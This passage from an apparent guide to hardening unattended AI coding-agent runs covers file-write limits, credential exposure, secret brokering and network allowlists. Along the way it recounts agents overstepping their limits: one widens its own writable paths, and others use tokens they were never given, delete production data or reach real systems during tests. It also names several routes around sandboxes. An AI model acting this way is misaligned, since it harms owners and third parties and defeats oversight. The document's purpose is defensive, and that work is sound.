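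The evaluation ran 15 scripted file-system attacks. With no defence, all 15 succeeded. A list of permitted tools and paths still let 11 through, and adding a command sandbox modelled on those in current products reduced that to 7. With ZTAC, none succeeded, though the broker held 5 for a reviewer instead of blocking them. Of the 74 attacks of all kinds, 56 got past the command sandbox and 2 got past ZTAC.

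The comparison is useful but favours ZTAC somewhat. Commey wrote both the defence and the attacks, tested on one small Python project, and used an imitation of commercial sandboxes instead of the products themselves. In some of the 56 cases, the attack targeted things such a sandbox does not try to protect, such as secrets inside the workspace. Commey also reports finding eight flaws in ZTAC during development. Seven were name-and-object gaps, which ZTAC was meant to close, and this is a good reason not to trust a home-made path check.

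ZTAC is also too restrictive at present for many long coding jobs. It completed 43 of 46 single operations but only 4 of 7 complete workflows, failing on a virtual environment, a build that started other programs, and one common way of committing changes. An operator checking an ordinary setup can still apply its central rule by resolving each path and then checking whether the resulting file belongs in L.

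### Programs outside the shell sandbox

MCP servers, which connect an agent to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol, run outside Claude Code's shell sandbox. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes a report that they bypass Codex's sandbox too. If an operator gives an MCP server for searching and editing documents access to the home directory, that directory is in the effective write set, even though every shell probe outside the workspace fails as it should.

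Access to the container engine's control socket has even larger consequences. Docker's background service listens on this socket for instructions to start and manage containers. Anthropic warns that allowing a sandboxed command to use it effectively grants access to the host system, so if the agent can reach the socket, the operator should count the whole host as writable. Many projects use Docker in their tests, but `docker` commands don't work in Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic suggests running them outside the sandbox, which lets the tests run but removes the write limit for those commands. For an unattended run, a separate container engine inside a virtual machine is better.

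The run should have a private package cache instead of write access to a shared one. Package managers keep downloaded libraries in a common folder, often in the home directory, so that several projects can use them. If the agent deletes this cache, the package manager can download everything again with a short delay, but altering it may affect every project that later takes a library from it. The shared cache therefore belongs in L for deletion but not for alteration, and a process that can write to the folder can usually do both. Anthropic gives a related warning about write access to folders that hold programs or to files that configure a user's shell, because other users or system processes may later run what the agent put there.

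The agent must also be unable to change the settings that define where it can write. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) describes an agent that, when asked to create a file, added the user's entire home directory to its list of writable paths and then wrote there. No attacker was involved, and from the agent's side the change was a reasonable way to finish the task. The paper's remedy is for the program to refuse any change the agent tries to make to that list. Claude Code's sandbox likewise stops shell commands from editing Claude Code's settings files.

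Claude Code combines the writable paths from the user's, the project's and the organisation's settings with paths from the rules that permit file edits, so no single settings file shows everything the sandbox allows. A folder that someone made writable months ago for a different job may still be on the list. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows only a warning and continues without it. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to `true` prevents Claude Code from starting in that case.

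### Workspace files that run later

A write limit controls where the agent can put files, but not what happens when another program executes them. Several kinds of file in an ordinary repository run automatically during normal development, and Docker advises treating them like a contribution from a stranger.

| File in the workspace | What makes it run | Where it runs |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Git hooks, in `.git/hooks/` | Committing, pushing and other Git actions | The developer's machine |
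| Build files, such as `Makefile` or the scripts in `package.json` | Building the project or installing its packages | The developer's machine or a build server |
| Editor tasks, such as `.vscode/tasks.json` | Opening the project in the editor | The developer's machine |
| CI workflows, such as those in `.github/workflows/` | Pushing the changes | The continuous-integration server, which builds and tests code automatically |

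An agent can accidentally cause damage outside the sandbox. For example, it might repair a build by adding a cleanup step that deletes the wrong folder. Inside the sandbox, the step fails harmlessly or the folder doesn't exist. When the developer runs the build on the host the next morning, with full rights, the step deletes the folder.

Commey tested the hostile version with eight attacks that left a file for some outside tool to run or follow. All eight succeeded against the imitation command sandbox. For some, the test then ran an ordinary command, as a developer would. For those that needed an interactive editor, it only checked that the harmful file was in place, which is a slightly weaker standard of success. The sandbox did not malfunction in any of the eight, because the agent was allowed to write in the workspace.

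ZTAC blocked three of these attacks and held five for review, using rules that name the files other tools are known to execute. Such a list is never complete. Commey points out that no rule of this kind can deal with a `Makefile` or a test that the agent has a legitimate reason to edit, so somebody has to read the change.

Plain `git diff` doesn't show every file the agent changed. It omits Git hooks, because they sit in Git's own folder, and new files that Git isn't yet tracking. `git status` lists those new files, but by default it leaves out any that the project has told Git to ignore. Many projects ignore their editor settings, so a reviewer who reads the entire diff can still miss a new editor task.

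The operator can reduce this risk before launch by making the hooks folder read-only and deciding where the results will go. Fetching the agent's commits into a clean clone leaves behind any new hooks and ignored files, since Git does not transfer them with commits. The clone will still include any build files, CI workflows and editor tasks that the agent committed, so the developer should read them before building the project or opening it in an editor. If the agent can push, its CI workflows may run on the server before anyone reviews them. Permission to push depends on the agent's identity, not on the file system.

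### Four checks and what each one misses

The operator should first list the mounts. On Linux, `findmnt` shows them from inside a container, and `docker inspect`, run on the host, shows which host folder each one maps to. For each writable mount, the operator checks whether the whole host folder belongs in L, including the parts the task will never need. The list can also include the container engine's socket, usually named `docker.sock`, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary file.

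A mount list doesn't show links inside a folder or helper programs running outside the container. It can also be ambiguous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes a report of a Codex sandbox that mounted the same workspace twice, once read-only and once writable, and the workspace ended up read-only. If the agent runs directly on the host, the list is of little help because it shows only the host's own disks.

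The second check is to find links that lead outside the workspace. On Linux and macOS, `find . -type l` lists symbolic links, and a short script can resolve each one and report any that end outside the workspace. On Windows, `dir /AL /S` lists both junctions and symbolic links. On the old mirror, this command should have listed the 614 junctions. Hard links need a separate search, `find . -type f -links +1`, which finds files with more than one name.

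Some of the links the scan finds will be harmless because they lead to places where the agent cannot write. The search for hard links doesn't show where a file's other names are, and some build tools and local clones routinely create hard links. More importantly, the scan covers only links that exist before launch. The agent may create others, or install a package that does, so a scan cannot replace a write limit that applies to a file's real location.

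The third check is to attempt harmless writes outside the workspace, using a worthless marker file in the parent folder, a neighbouring repository and the home directory. The attempts should go through every tool that can write. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports similar attempts with Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, using the file tool, the shell, a symbolic link and a path containing `..` (the parent folder). In the default mode and the mode that accepts edits automatically, Codex's sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt both held. With approvals bypassed, only Gemini CLI's file tool still checked the path, and nothing checked the shell. Gemini CLI's model reached the forbidden location through its shell in all five runs, so testing the file tool alone would have wrongly suggested that the location was protected.

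The probe should create a file, append a line to an existing marker file and delete another marker file, all in the same folder, because a process that can do one of these may not be able to do the others. On Linux and macOS, the right to delete a file normally depends on the folder that contains it, while the right to change its contents depends on the file itself. An agent may therefore be able to delete a file that it cannot edit, so marking an important file as read-only gives little protection against a recursive delete. The results cover only the folders that the operator tried, and they cover an MCP server only if the probe uses that server's own tools.

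The fourth check is that the environment contains no real person's home directory. Inside a container, `~` is the container's own home directory, and the host's may be mounted elsewhere, so looking at `~` isn't enough. The operator can put a marker with an unusual name at the top of the real home directory and search for it from inside the environment, and can also compare the host folders in the mount list with the home directory's path. The search misses a mount that starts lower down, such as the Documents folder alone, but comparing the paths catches it. If the agent runs directly on the host, there is no separate mount to look for. The agent then needs its own operating-system account with an empty home directory, and the write probe, run from that account, must fail in every other user's home directory.

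## Which identities and credentials the agent can use

File limits protect the machine where the agent runs, but a database, hosted repository or cloud account is usually elsewhere, and the agent changes it by sending a request to a service. Whether the service carries out the request depends on the agent's identity (the account or role the service recognises) and that identity's permissions. The agent proves its identity with a credential, such as a password, key or access token. A production credential is one that can read or change live systems or real users' data.

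Owners often say that a planned run has "no production secrets". That phrase runs together four separate facts about a credential:

1. It is present somewhere in the agent's environment.
2. A process in the run can read it.
3. A service accepts it.
4. The identity behind it has permission to do harm.

A secret's age is a poor reason to assume that it no longer works. According to *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a report by the security vendor GitGuardian, 64% of secrets that leaked in 2022 still work. Many secrets left in files no longer do, however. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP servers, of which 2,117, or about 9%, were valid.

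An agent can also use a credential that none of its processes can read. For example, the program `ssh-agent` keeps a developer's private keys in memory and signs login requests with them. Any process that can contact it can log in to the developer's servers without seeing a key. The owner therefore needs to check which credentials the run can use as well as which it can read.

A token labelled "staging" (the rehearsal copy of a live system) may still do harm. The service ignores the label when checking permissions. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) reports several web applications that used the same credentials in production and test environments because the build process put the same secrets into every version. A staging token may also cover a whole account, including live systems. Even a token that can read only staging exposes real customers' records if somebody copied the live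 database there.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that an agent was doing routine work in the company's staging environment on 24 April 2026. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.

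The agent found the Railway token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request, which deleted the volume holding the production database, along with the volume-level backups. The whole thing took nine seconds. Crane fell back on a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

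When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's later account of its reasons is weak evidence of what led to the action. The request itself is certain, because Railway published the same one.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's response by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, reports that the company recovered the database. Tom's Hardware quotes Crane confirming this on 27 April. Abdelwahab explains that customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but the older API that the agent called deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that API.

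The two accounts disagree about how far Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane writes that they could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root". Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace, and for one project or a single environment within it. Crane's token covered the whole account, the broadest choice. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token-creation process didn't make the right choice obvious.

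Both are partly right. A token confined to the staging environment should not have been able to delete a production volume. But Crane needed to manage domains for his services, and a project token for production could presumably have deleted production volumes too. OAuth, which lets a user approve specific access for an outside application, is the only option Abdelwahab describes as having more detailed permissions.

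Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, writes that PocketOS used the agent on live infrastructure instead of keeping it in a test environment. This is compatible with Crane's account, because the task concerned staging but a credential for the live system was within the agent's reach. Before the session, Crane could honestly have said that it involved no production secrets. Even a reviewer who found the token would probably have approved it, since it was meant for managing domains. Only someone who checked what Railway would let the token do would have seen the danger.

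### Permissions inherited from a person

Amazon had a smaller incident in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had let the company's Kiro coding agent change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

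Amazon blames the outage on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the outage interrupted one service, the cost-tracking tool AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that the same misconfigured role could have caused trouble with any developer tool. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

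Amazon blamed the one thing a launch check can examine, so an owner preparing a run can accept its explanation in full. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave them the same permissions. The choice of agent or engineer still matters, because an agent looking for the shortest way to finish a job may immediately use an excessive permission that an engineer has held for years without using. Amazon has since required a second person to review production access. Nobody is there to do this in an unattended run, so it is safer to give the agent an identity with no production access.

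The third case caused no reported damage. In Renuo's *Safe Ways to Use AI Agents* (2026), Alessandro Rodi, a developer at the Swiss software company, recalls using an agent to build an integration with Redmine, the company's ticketing system. The agent found `REDMINE_API_KEY` in his environment and began fetching data from the production system. Rodi had not given the agent the key for this task; the agent had inherited it from his shell. The session record no longer exists, so this account relies on his memory.

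*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes such cases as gaps between an agent's mandate and its authority, and notes that a software update is rarely enough to close them. These gaps can exist even when the software works correctly. Railway, for instance, accepted a valid token that permitted the requested operation.

### Where identities come from

An agent that starts in a developer's ordinary account can pick up identities from at least seven places.

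| Source | What the agent may find | How to check before launch |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Environment variables | Keys that the shell passes to every program it starts | List the variables' names from inside the environment |
| Repository files | `.env` files, scripts, settings and old commits | Scan the files and the Git history |
| Home-directory configuration | `~/.aws/credentials`, `~/.kube/config`, `~/.npmrc`, `~/.netrc` | Confirm that these files are absent |
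| Logged-in command-line tools | Open sessions in tools such as `gh`, `aws` and `gcloud` | Run each tool's command for showing the current account |
| Key agents | Use of a private key without sight of it | Run `ssh-add -l`, which lists the keys `ssh-agent` holds |
| Cloud metadata services | Temporary credentials for the machine's own role | Request them from inside the environment |
| Connected tools | Tokens that an MCP server uses on the agent's behalf | Review each server's account and permissions |

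Cloud metadata services are easy to forget because they require no credential file or login. A cloud virtual machine can request credentials for its own role from a special local address. If an administrator gave that role wide permissions, any process that can reach the address may be able to use them.

Connected tools are hard to find by scanning because their tokens may be in a different process or on another company's server. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% needed credentials. Some 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. An owner should count each connected tool as an identity of the agent, with the permissions its token grants.

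### Scanning for secrets

The launcher should scan for secrets from inside the environment it has built, as the agent's user. It should report where each secret is without printing its value, so that the scan doesn't copy secrets into logs. The scan should run before the model starts, so that nothing it finds enters the conversation. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) worked this way in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* when they tested a sandbox for exposed keys. Their scripts checked environment variables, twelve common credential paths and mounted secret folders, and recorded only counts and yes-or-no results.

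Scanners such as Gitleaks and TruffleHog mostly look for the recognisable formats of commercial keys, so they often miss an ordinary word used as a password in a command. When a Claude Code user approves a command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the exact command, including any password in it, in `.claude/settings.local.json`. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file, containing 2,539 secrets, including a production database password and an administrator's cloud key.

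A project where agents have worked before therefore needs an extra search through saved permissions, chat transcripts, memory files and handoff notes. Searching for the text that comes before a password, such as `PGPASSWORD=` or `Authorization: Bearer`, finds some of what the scanners miss. No search finds everything, and an empty result is much more convincing for a fresh container with one mounted repository than for a laptop used for five years.

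It is easier to list the environment variables an agent may receive than to find every one that should be withheld. Renuo demonstrates this with a sandboxing tool called nono. The developer set `TEST_ENV_TOKEN` to a dummy value and asked Claude Code to show it. With nono's standard Claude profile, Claude Code printed the value, even though the sandbox was working. The developer then wrote a profile that passed on only a few harmless variables, such as `PATH` and `HOME`, and Claude Code could no longer find the value. This test is worth copying because it exposes no real secret and shows the result both with and without the leak.

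A deny rule for `.env` has the same gap as other deny rules, so leaving the file out of the environment is more reliable.

When a scan finds a secret that the run doesn't need, the owner should remove it without testing whether it works. Testing a key means using it, and it may belong to a colleague. A failed test is poor evidence that the key is safe. *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* claims that ranking secrets only by whether they pass a validity check misses 46% of the critical ones. Its publisher, GitGuardian, sells secret-detection products, but the figure is still a reason to treat an unconfirmed key as live.

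### Asking each service what the agent may do

For the remaining credentials, the launcher queries each service for the account in use and its permissions. Many services support this as a read-only query.

| Service | Which account is in use | What the account may do |
| :- | :- | :- |
| GitHub | `gh auth status` | The same command lists the scopes of older-style tokens; newer ones need a look at the token's settings |
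| AWS | `aws sts get-caller-identity` | `aws iam simulate-principal-policy`, with a list of dangerous operations |
| Kubernetes | `kubectl auth whoami` | `kubectl auth can-i --list` |
| PostgreSQL | `SELECT current_user, current_database();` | The role's attributes, its privileges and the tables it owns |

These permission queries are better than trying the destructive action. The owner can test file deletion on a worthless marker file, but there is seldom an equally harmless way to test whether a token can delete a database. If the token has permission, the test deletes the database.

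These answers can be incomplete. AWS's simulator may not take account of every policy that applies to a real request. In PostgreSQL, permission to delete rows is separate from the power to drop a whole table, which normally belongs to the table's owner. In Kubernetes, the list covers one namespace (a subdivision of the cluster) at a time. The owner should therefore ask whether the agent can cause specific disasters, such as deleting a database, overwriting the main branch or reading customer records, rather than rely on a role name like "developer".

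If a service has no such query, the owner has to read the documentation or the token's settings. If those are unclear, the owner has to assume that the token can do anything its account can do. On that assumption, Crane's domain token would have been unfit for a staging run. As with any probe, a query that fails or times out stops the launch.

The owner also needs a standard to compare the answers with. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) proposes deriving permissions from the task, so that an agent sent to fix a failing test doesn't also get write access to the deployment pipeline. This is much easier if the agent has its own account, which the owner can restrict or revoke without affecting anyone else's access. *Agent Authenticator* identifies another problem that a separate account solves: services cannot distinguish an agent's actions from those of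 the person whose login it borrowed.

### Checking the environment and the expiry date

A connection string combines a server's address, a database name and often a login. An address like `db-staging` can point to the live server after someone rearranges the systems. The launcher should therefore connect with each string and compare the server, database or account number that comes back with a list of known production ones. Adding a small table to each database, containing only the word "staging" or "production", makes this check more reliable.

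This confirms where the string points, but the credential may also work elsewhere. To check whether production accepts the staging credential, the owner can use it to run a read-only identity query against the production service, which should fail. The owner has to run the query from a machine that can reach production, because a blocked connection would make it fail even if production accepts the credential.

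Credential expiry needs checking because a long run may outlast its credentials. For example, a GitHub App's installation token expires after one hour, but an overnight run may need to push its work after eight hours. An expired credential can make the job fail. It may also lead the agent to look for another credential, as the agent at PocketOS did after a credential mismatch.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, measured how often coding agents misuse a credential belonging to someone else. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had a second model continue each one by playing the user and writing the results of the agent's commands. The simulated user asked the agent to push its changes and open a pull request. The service rejected the agent's credential, and a nearby file contained a valid one belonging to a named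 colleague. Each of the three models tested misused the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of its 100 sessions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so most often.

Those rates are low for a single session, but the risk grows with the number of runs. If this happened in 20 runs, each with an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one misuse would be about 18%. At 6% it would be about 71%. The experiment allowed at most three exchanges after the cut, so it does not show what an agent would do after failing to log in for several hours. It also did not involve real services, although the models hardly ever said they suspected a test.

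The owner should check that each credential lasts for the planned length of the run, plus some margin. A token that lasts a year would pass this check, but it would stay valid long after the run and be dangerous if it leaked. It is better to have a program outside the agent's environment renew short-lived credentials during the run. If renewal fails, the run should stop, and the agent should not be able to find a spare credential.

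### Placeholders instead of keys

Credential brokering keeps the real key out of the agent's environment altogether. The agent has only a placeholder, and a proxy outside the environment adds the key to its requests. *Tracekit Box*, an open-source system by Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, is a clear example. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine with no network card, so that all traffic has to pass through the host:

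1. The owner gives the key to the proxy and names the exact servers that may receive it, along with the part of the request where it belongs.
2. Inside the virtual machine, the agent sees a made-up value, such as `tkbox_GH_` followed by 32 random-looking characters.
3. The agent uses this value in its requests as if it were the key.
4. If a request is going to a named server and the placeholder is in the right part, the proxy swaps in the real key and forwards the request.
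5. If the key appears in the reply, the proxy removes it before the agent sees the reply.

Before starting the virtual machine, the system also searches the workspace, environment variables and command line for real keys, and does not start the machine if it finds one. This launch check is useful, but it covers only keys that the owner has registered, so it would miss a forgotten token like the one at PocketOS.

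Kenney and colleagues tested a commercial broker, Corvic Security Vault, with 16 probes from inside its sandbox, and all gave the expected result. The enablement probe, a request to GitHub for the current user's details, succeeded though the code that sent it held no key. The key did not appear in the environment, in the credential files the researchers looked for, or in requests to three outside services that repeat back what they receive. Two cloud metadata addresses did not respond.

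The researchers work for the company that makes the product and ran only 16 probes, but they tested the right things and reported a failure. The key for a second connector was stored safely, but the connector sent it in the wrong part of the request, so the service refused it.

A brokered run can still use production credentials, even though the agent never sees them. As Kenney and colleagues put it, "a valid token with write authority remains a valid token with write authority". They scored eight threats from 1 to 25 before and after brokering. The score for an agent finding a key in its environment fell from 20 to 4, while the score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the reasoning behind them is sound, because the service treats a request with a genuine key the same way whether or not the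 agent has seen the key. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a similar proxy for AI agents in healthcare, also acknowledges that an attacker who takes over an agent can still use the proxy.

If PocketOS had registered Crane's token with a broker for that session, the agent could still have deleted the same volume, using a placeholder instead of the token itself. Brokering would have helped if the company had registered only the credentials that the staging task needed and left no others within the agent's reach. Brokering is useful because it makes the owner choose the agent's identities one by one. It also makes it much harder to steal a key and use it later from another machine, whereas network limits alone would not stop the agent from holding the key.

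A broker can limit what an agent does with a key if it checks the request as well as the destination. In *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026), the proxy adds a key only if the request's method and path match the rules for that key. It could let an agent read issues from a service but not delete a repository, even if the key allowed both. This works when different operations have different addresses, but Railway's interface uses GraphQL, in which operations share one address and the request body specifies what to do. The request that deleted the PocketOS volume would have matched any path rule that let the agent manage domains, so a proxy would have had to read the body to stop it.

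*SUDP* (2026) proposes delegating a single authorised use of a secret. A person, or another agent with suitable authority, approves one specific operation, and a separate custodian performs it with the key. This would address the authority that ordinary brokering leaves in place. In an overnight run, though, the person would have to approve the operations in advance or let the agent wait until morning, so the approach is more practical for a final deployment than for hundreds of routine requests.

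For most runs, it is simpler to reduce the permissions at the service, where the limits apply however the request arrives. The owner should still run the permission queries through the broker, using the placeholder, because the scan will find no keys even if the broker holds an administrator's key.

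## Which networks and services the agent can reach

Network reach is the set of destinations that any process in the run can contact, directly or through an intermediary. Limiting it can contain the mistake of giving the run an identity it shouldn't have, because a credential for a production database does no harm if no request from the run can reach that database.

An agent can reach more networks and services through intermediaries than it can directly from its shell. If the agent pushes code to a hosted repository and the push starts a build, the build server runs that code with its own network connection. An MCP server on a developer's laptop may be able to query the office database even when the shell cannot. The run's network reach includes that database and everything the build server can contact.

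A proxy setting tells programs to send their traffic through an intermediary, but programs can ignore it, so it doesn't establish what the agent can reach. Neither does a list of the sites the task needs, because the environment may allow different ones. When building Boundary-Bench, Davidovich and colleagues checked the official solutions to its 89 tasks and found that 36 needed at least one outside site, with 30 different domains in all. The allowlist in their strictest policy has 205 entries but covers only 9 of those 30 domains. Nearly all of its entries served none of the official solutions, though a few carry the agent's traffic to its model.

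### How default-deny egress works

Under default-deny egress, the environment refuses all outgoing traffic except to listed destinations. Boundary-Bench builds this from ordinary Linux components:

1. A program asks the proxy, which listens on an address inside the same machine, to connect to a named site.
2. The proxy compares the name with the allowlist. The entry `openrouter.ai` matches only that exact name, while `*.openrouter.ai` matches names below it, such as `api.openrouter.ai`. If nothing matches, the program gets an HTTP 403 error.
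3. The proxy looks up the numerical address behind the name and refuses the request if that address is in a forbidden range.
4. If the request passes both checks, the proxy makes the connection on the program's behalf.
5. A firewall rule rejects anything the agent's user tries to send by another route.

The proxy limits the agent only because the firewall rule enforces it. The rule applies to a user account, so it covers every child process running under that account, but not a process that switches to a different one. Boundary-Bench therefore also prevents the agent from gaining administrator rights. If an owner copies the firewall rule but lets the agent use `sudo`, the agent could bypass the rule by running a process under another account.

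The second check on addresses is needed because whoever controls a permitted domain can point its name to a machine inside the owner's network. A name lookup is itself outgoing traffic, so it is better if only the proxy can make one.

The forbidden ranges include private addresses, such as those beginning with 10 or 192.168, which homes and organisations use for internal machines. Databases and administration pages on these networks often accept any request from inside the network, which may include requests from the agent's environment. Boundary-Bench also blocks the ports used to control the cloud platform that runs its sandboxes.

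The agent's firewall also always blocks the cloud metadata address, usually 169.254.169.254, so that the agent can't use the machine's own role. The proxy has to block this address too, because the agent's firewall rule doesn't apply to the proxy, which could otherwise fetch the role's credentials for the agent.

Claude Code's shell sandbox also uses a proxy, which runs outside the sandbox and initially allows no domains. However, according to Anthropic's documentation, when the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude Code may retry it outside the sandbox, subject to the usual approval. In an unattended run, a rule or the classifier gives that approval, and in `bypassPermissions` mode presumably none is required. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` turns off this fallback.

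Commands listed under `excludedCommands` still run outside the sandbox, so its network limit doesn't apply to them. Anthropic suggests adding `gh`, `gcloud` and `terraform` to that list if they fail on macOS, but developers use these tools to change repositories, cloud accounts and infrastructure. They are among the commands that can do the most damage beyond the local machine.

### What an allowlist entry permits

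Boundary-Bench adapted its 205 domains from the default list for Claude Code on the web, so many ordinary runs probably start with a similar list. It includes code hosts, package registries, operating-system mirrors, the large cloud providers and several monitoring services. The last two columns below are based on how these services work, not on tests in the paper.

| Entry | Why a coding job might need it | What else it permits | A narrower choice |
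| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| `github.com` and `api.github.com` | Cloning code and reading issues | Uploading files, and changing or deleting any repository the identity controls | A clone made before launch, with no GitHub access during the run |
| `*.amazonaws.com` | Downloading public data | Using any AWS service the identity can use, and contacting other customers' storage | The exact name of one storage location |
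| `registry.npmjs.org` | Installing JavaScript packages | Publishing packages, given a suitable login | A read-only local mirror |
| `http-intake.logs.datadoghq.com` | Sending logs to a monitoring service | Sending any other text there, given a key | Leaving the entry out |

Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as `github.com` can let data out. Anyone can have a GitHub account, and allowing the domain gives the agent network access to strangers' repositories as well as the owner's. Restricting the agent's permissions on the owner's repositories doesn't prevent uploads to a stranger's account. The Cowork incident, in which an agent uploaded private documents through a permitted Anthropic service, had the same cause.

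A wildcard for a whole cloud provider is broader still. Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, is not on Boundary-Bench's list, but Davidovich and colleagues solved one task with identical model files from a copy in Amazon's storage. Of the blocked domains that the official solutions needed, only Hugging Face's made a task impossible on network grounds alone, because that task required a file with no permitted copy. Permitted hosts had an equivalent for everything else. This breadth makes work easier, but it also makes the list a poor guide to what can enter the environment.

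Railway, the host in the PocketOS incident, is not on the list either, so this policy would have blocked the request that deleted the company's database, whichever token the agent had found. But PocketOS's staging environment was also at Railway, so the company might well have added Railway to the list for the task. Requests about staging and production would then have gone to the same permitted address.

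An allowlist of hostnames can separate reading from writing only if the service uses different hostnames for them. Python's package index normally takes uploads at `upload.pypi.org`. Boundary-Bench's allowlist omits that hostname, so an agent can install Python packages but can't publish them the usual way. The JavaScript registry uses one hostname for both, so to block publishing the owner needs a read-only identity, a local mirror, or a proxy that decrypts requests and checks what they do. Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, but users can substitute one that does.

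Davidovich and colleagues measured how much the restrictions reduce performance, not how well they provide security. They also chose not to add domains for particular tasks, because that would have tailored the list to the benchmark. Someone preparing a single job should instead start with an empty list and add only the domains the job uses. If a wildcard is unavoidable, Claude Code's `deniedDomains` setting can still exclude particular domains that it matches.

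### Network for installation, none for execution

Many jobs need the network only to install packages, so their runs can have a connection for that stage and none afterwards. Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) used this arrangement in *CodeAlchemy* to run millions of programs based on public source code and record what each one did. The programs depended on thousands of outside libraries, so the network had to be available at the start.

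During setup, the sandbox could reach the network only through a proxy that allowed connections to a list of trusted package registries, including those for Python, JavaScript, Java, Rust and Ruby. The proxy looked up the registries' addresses in advance and blocked every other domain. Downloaded packages stayed in temporary storage inside the sandbox, where the program could use them later.

Before running the program, the system ended every process left over from setup, because any still running would keep its old network connection and could relay traffic for the program. It then ran the program in a new network namespace with no connection to the outside. A network namespace is a separate view of the network that Linux gives to a group of processes.

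The researchers ran 288 of these sandboxes in parallel on 12 machines, so the method is practical at scale. They describe it in an appendix and report no test of its security. Installing a package during setup can run its publisher's code while the network is still available, so secrets and private files that the installation does not need should stay out of the environment until the network is off.

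A coding agent complicates the second stage because the harness has to contact its model. One solution is to run the harness outside the sandbox and send only its commands in, so that the processes running the project's code have no network access. The harness's own tools then need separate limits. Another solution is to allow only a connection to the model's service, but the Cowork incident showed that even this can carry files out if the service accepts uploads.

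The agent may also need another package partway through the run. A local mirror filled before launch can supply it without restoring internet access, as long as the mirror cannot fetch new material from outside on request.

### The test environments that were not closed

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some test environments provided by an outside firm, Irregular, had live internet access, although Anthropic had believed they were closed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the exercises, in which a model had to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of text. Every prompt included a statement that the model had no internet access, but it had access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

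Claude models reached real systems, which they mostly assumed were part of the exercise, and gained unauthorised access to the infrastructure of three organisations. In the most serious case, they extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published a harmful package that ran on 15 real systems. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had contacted by the time of its statement had noticed anything.

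Anthropic and Irregular had not known about the connection either. Anthropic found it by reviewing 141,006 past runs, and writes that carefully validating every internet path beforehand would have helped reveal it sooner. In OpenAI's case, which prompted the review, the models had instead escaped an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.

The first review missed some transcripts. In September, Anthropic reported a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts and a fourth incident that occurred in January. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, all four incidents occurred in evaluations built by the same partner, so they may reflect one recurring mistake.

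The consequences are not typical of coding work, since the models were told to attack and ran without the safeguards of released products. But anyone could make the network mistake. Two parties understood the environment differently, and the prompt stated one party's understanding as fact.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company's new practices for cybersecurity evaluations call for a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The sandbox connects only to the model's service, with the keys kept outside the sandbox, and someone must verify this configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic has also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

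The new practices also change prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording is still the right instruction if the environment turns out to be connected, whereas the old wording would give the model a reason to treat a real website as fictional. Owners of coding runs can easily make the same change.

In October, Anthropic reported further problems in evaluations and internal work that used the web. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases where Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it has found as minimal. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company has restricted live internet access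 across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic has also moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others.

In one case The Tribune describes, a model submitted a police tip form containing invented information, and the recipient's system flagged it as spam. Public forms like this often require no login, so removing every credential from a run does not make its web access read-only.

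### Probing the network before launch

As with the earlier probes, the launcher should run these as the agent's user and check each result from outside the environment.

| Probe | A pass | What could mislead |
| :- | :- | :- |
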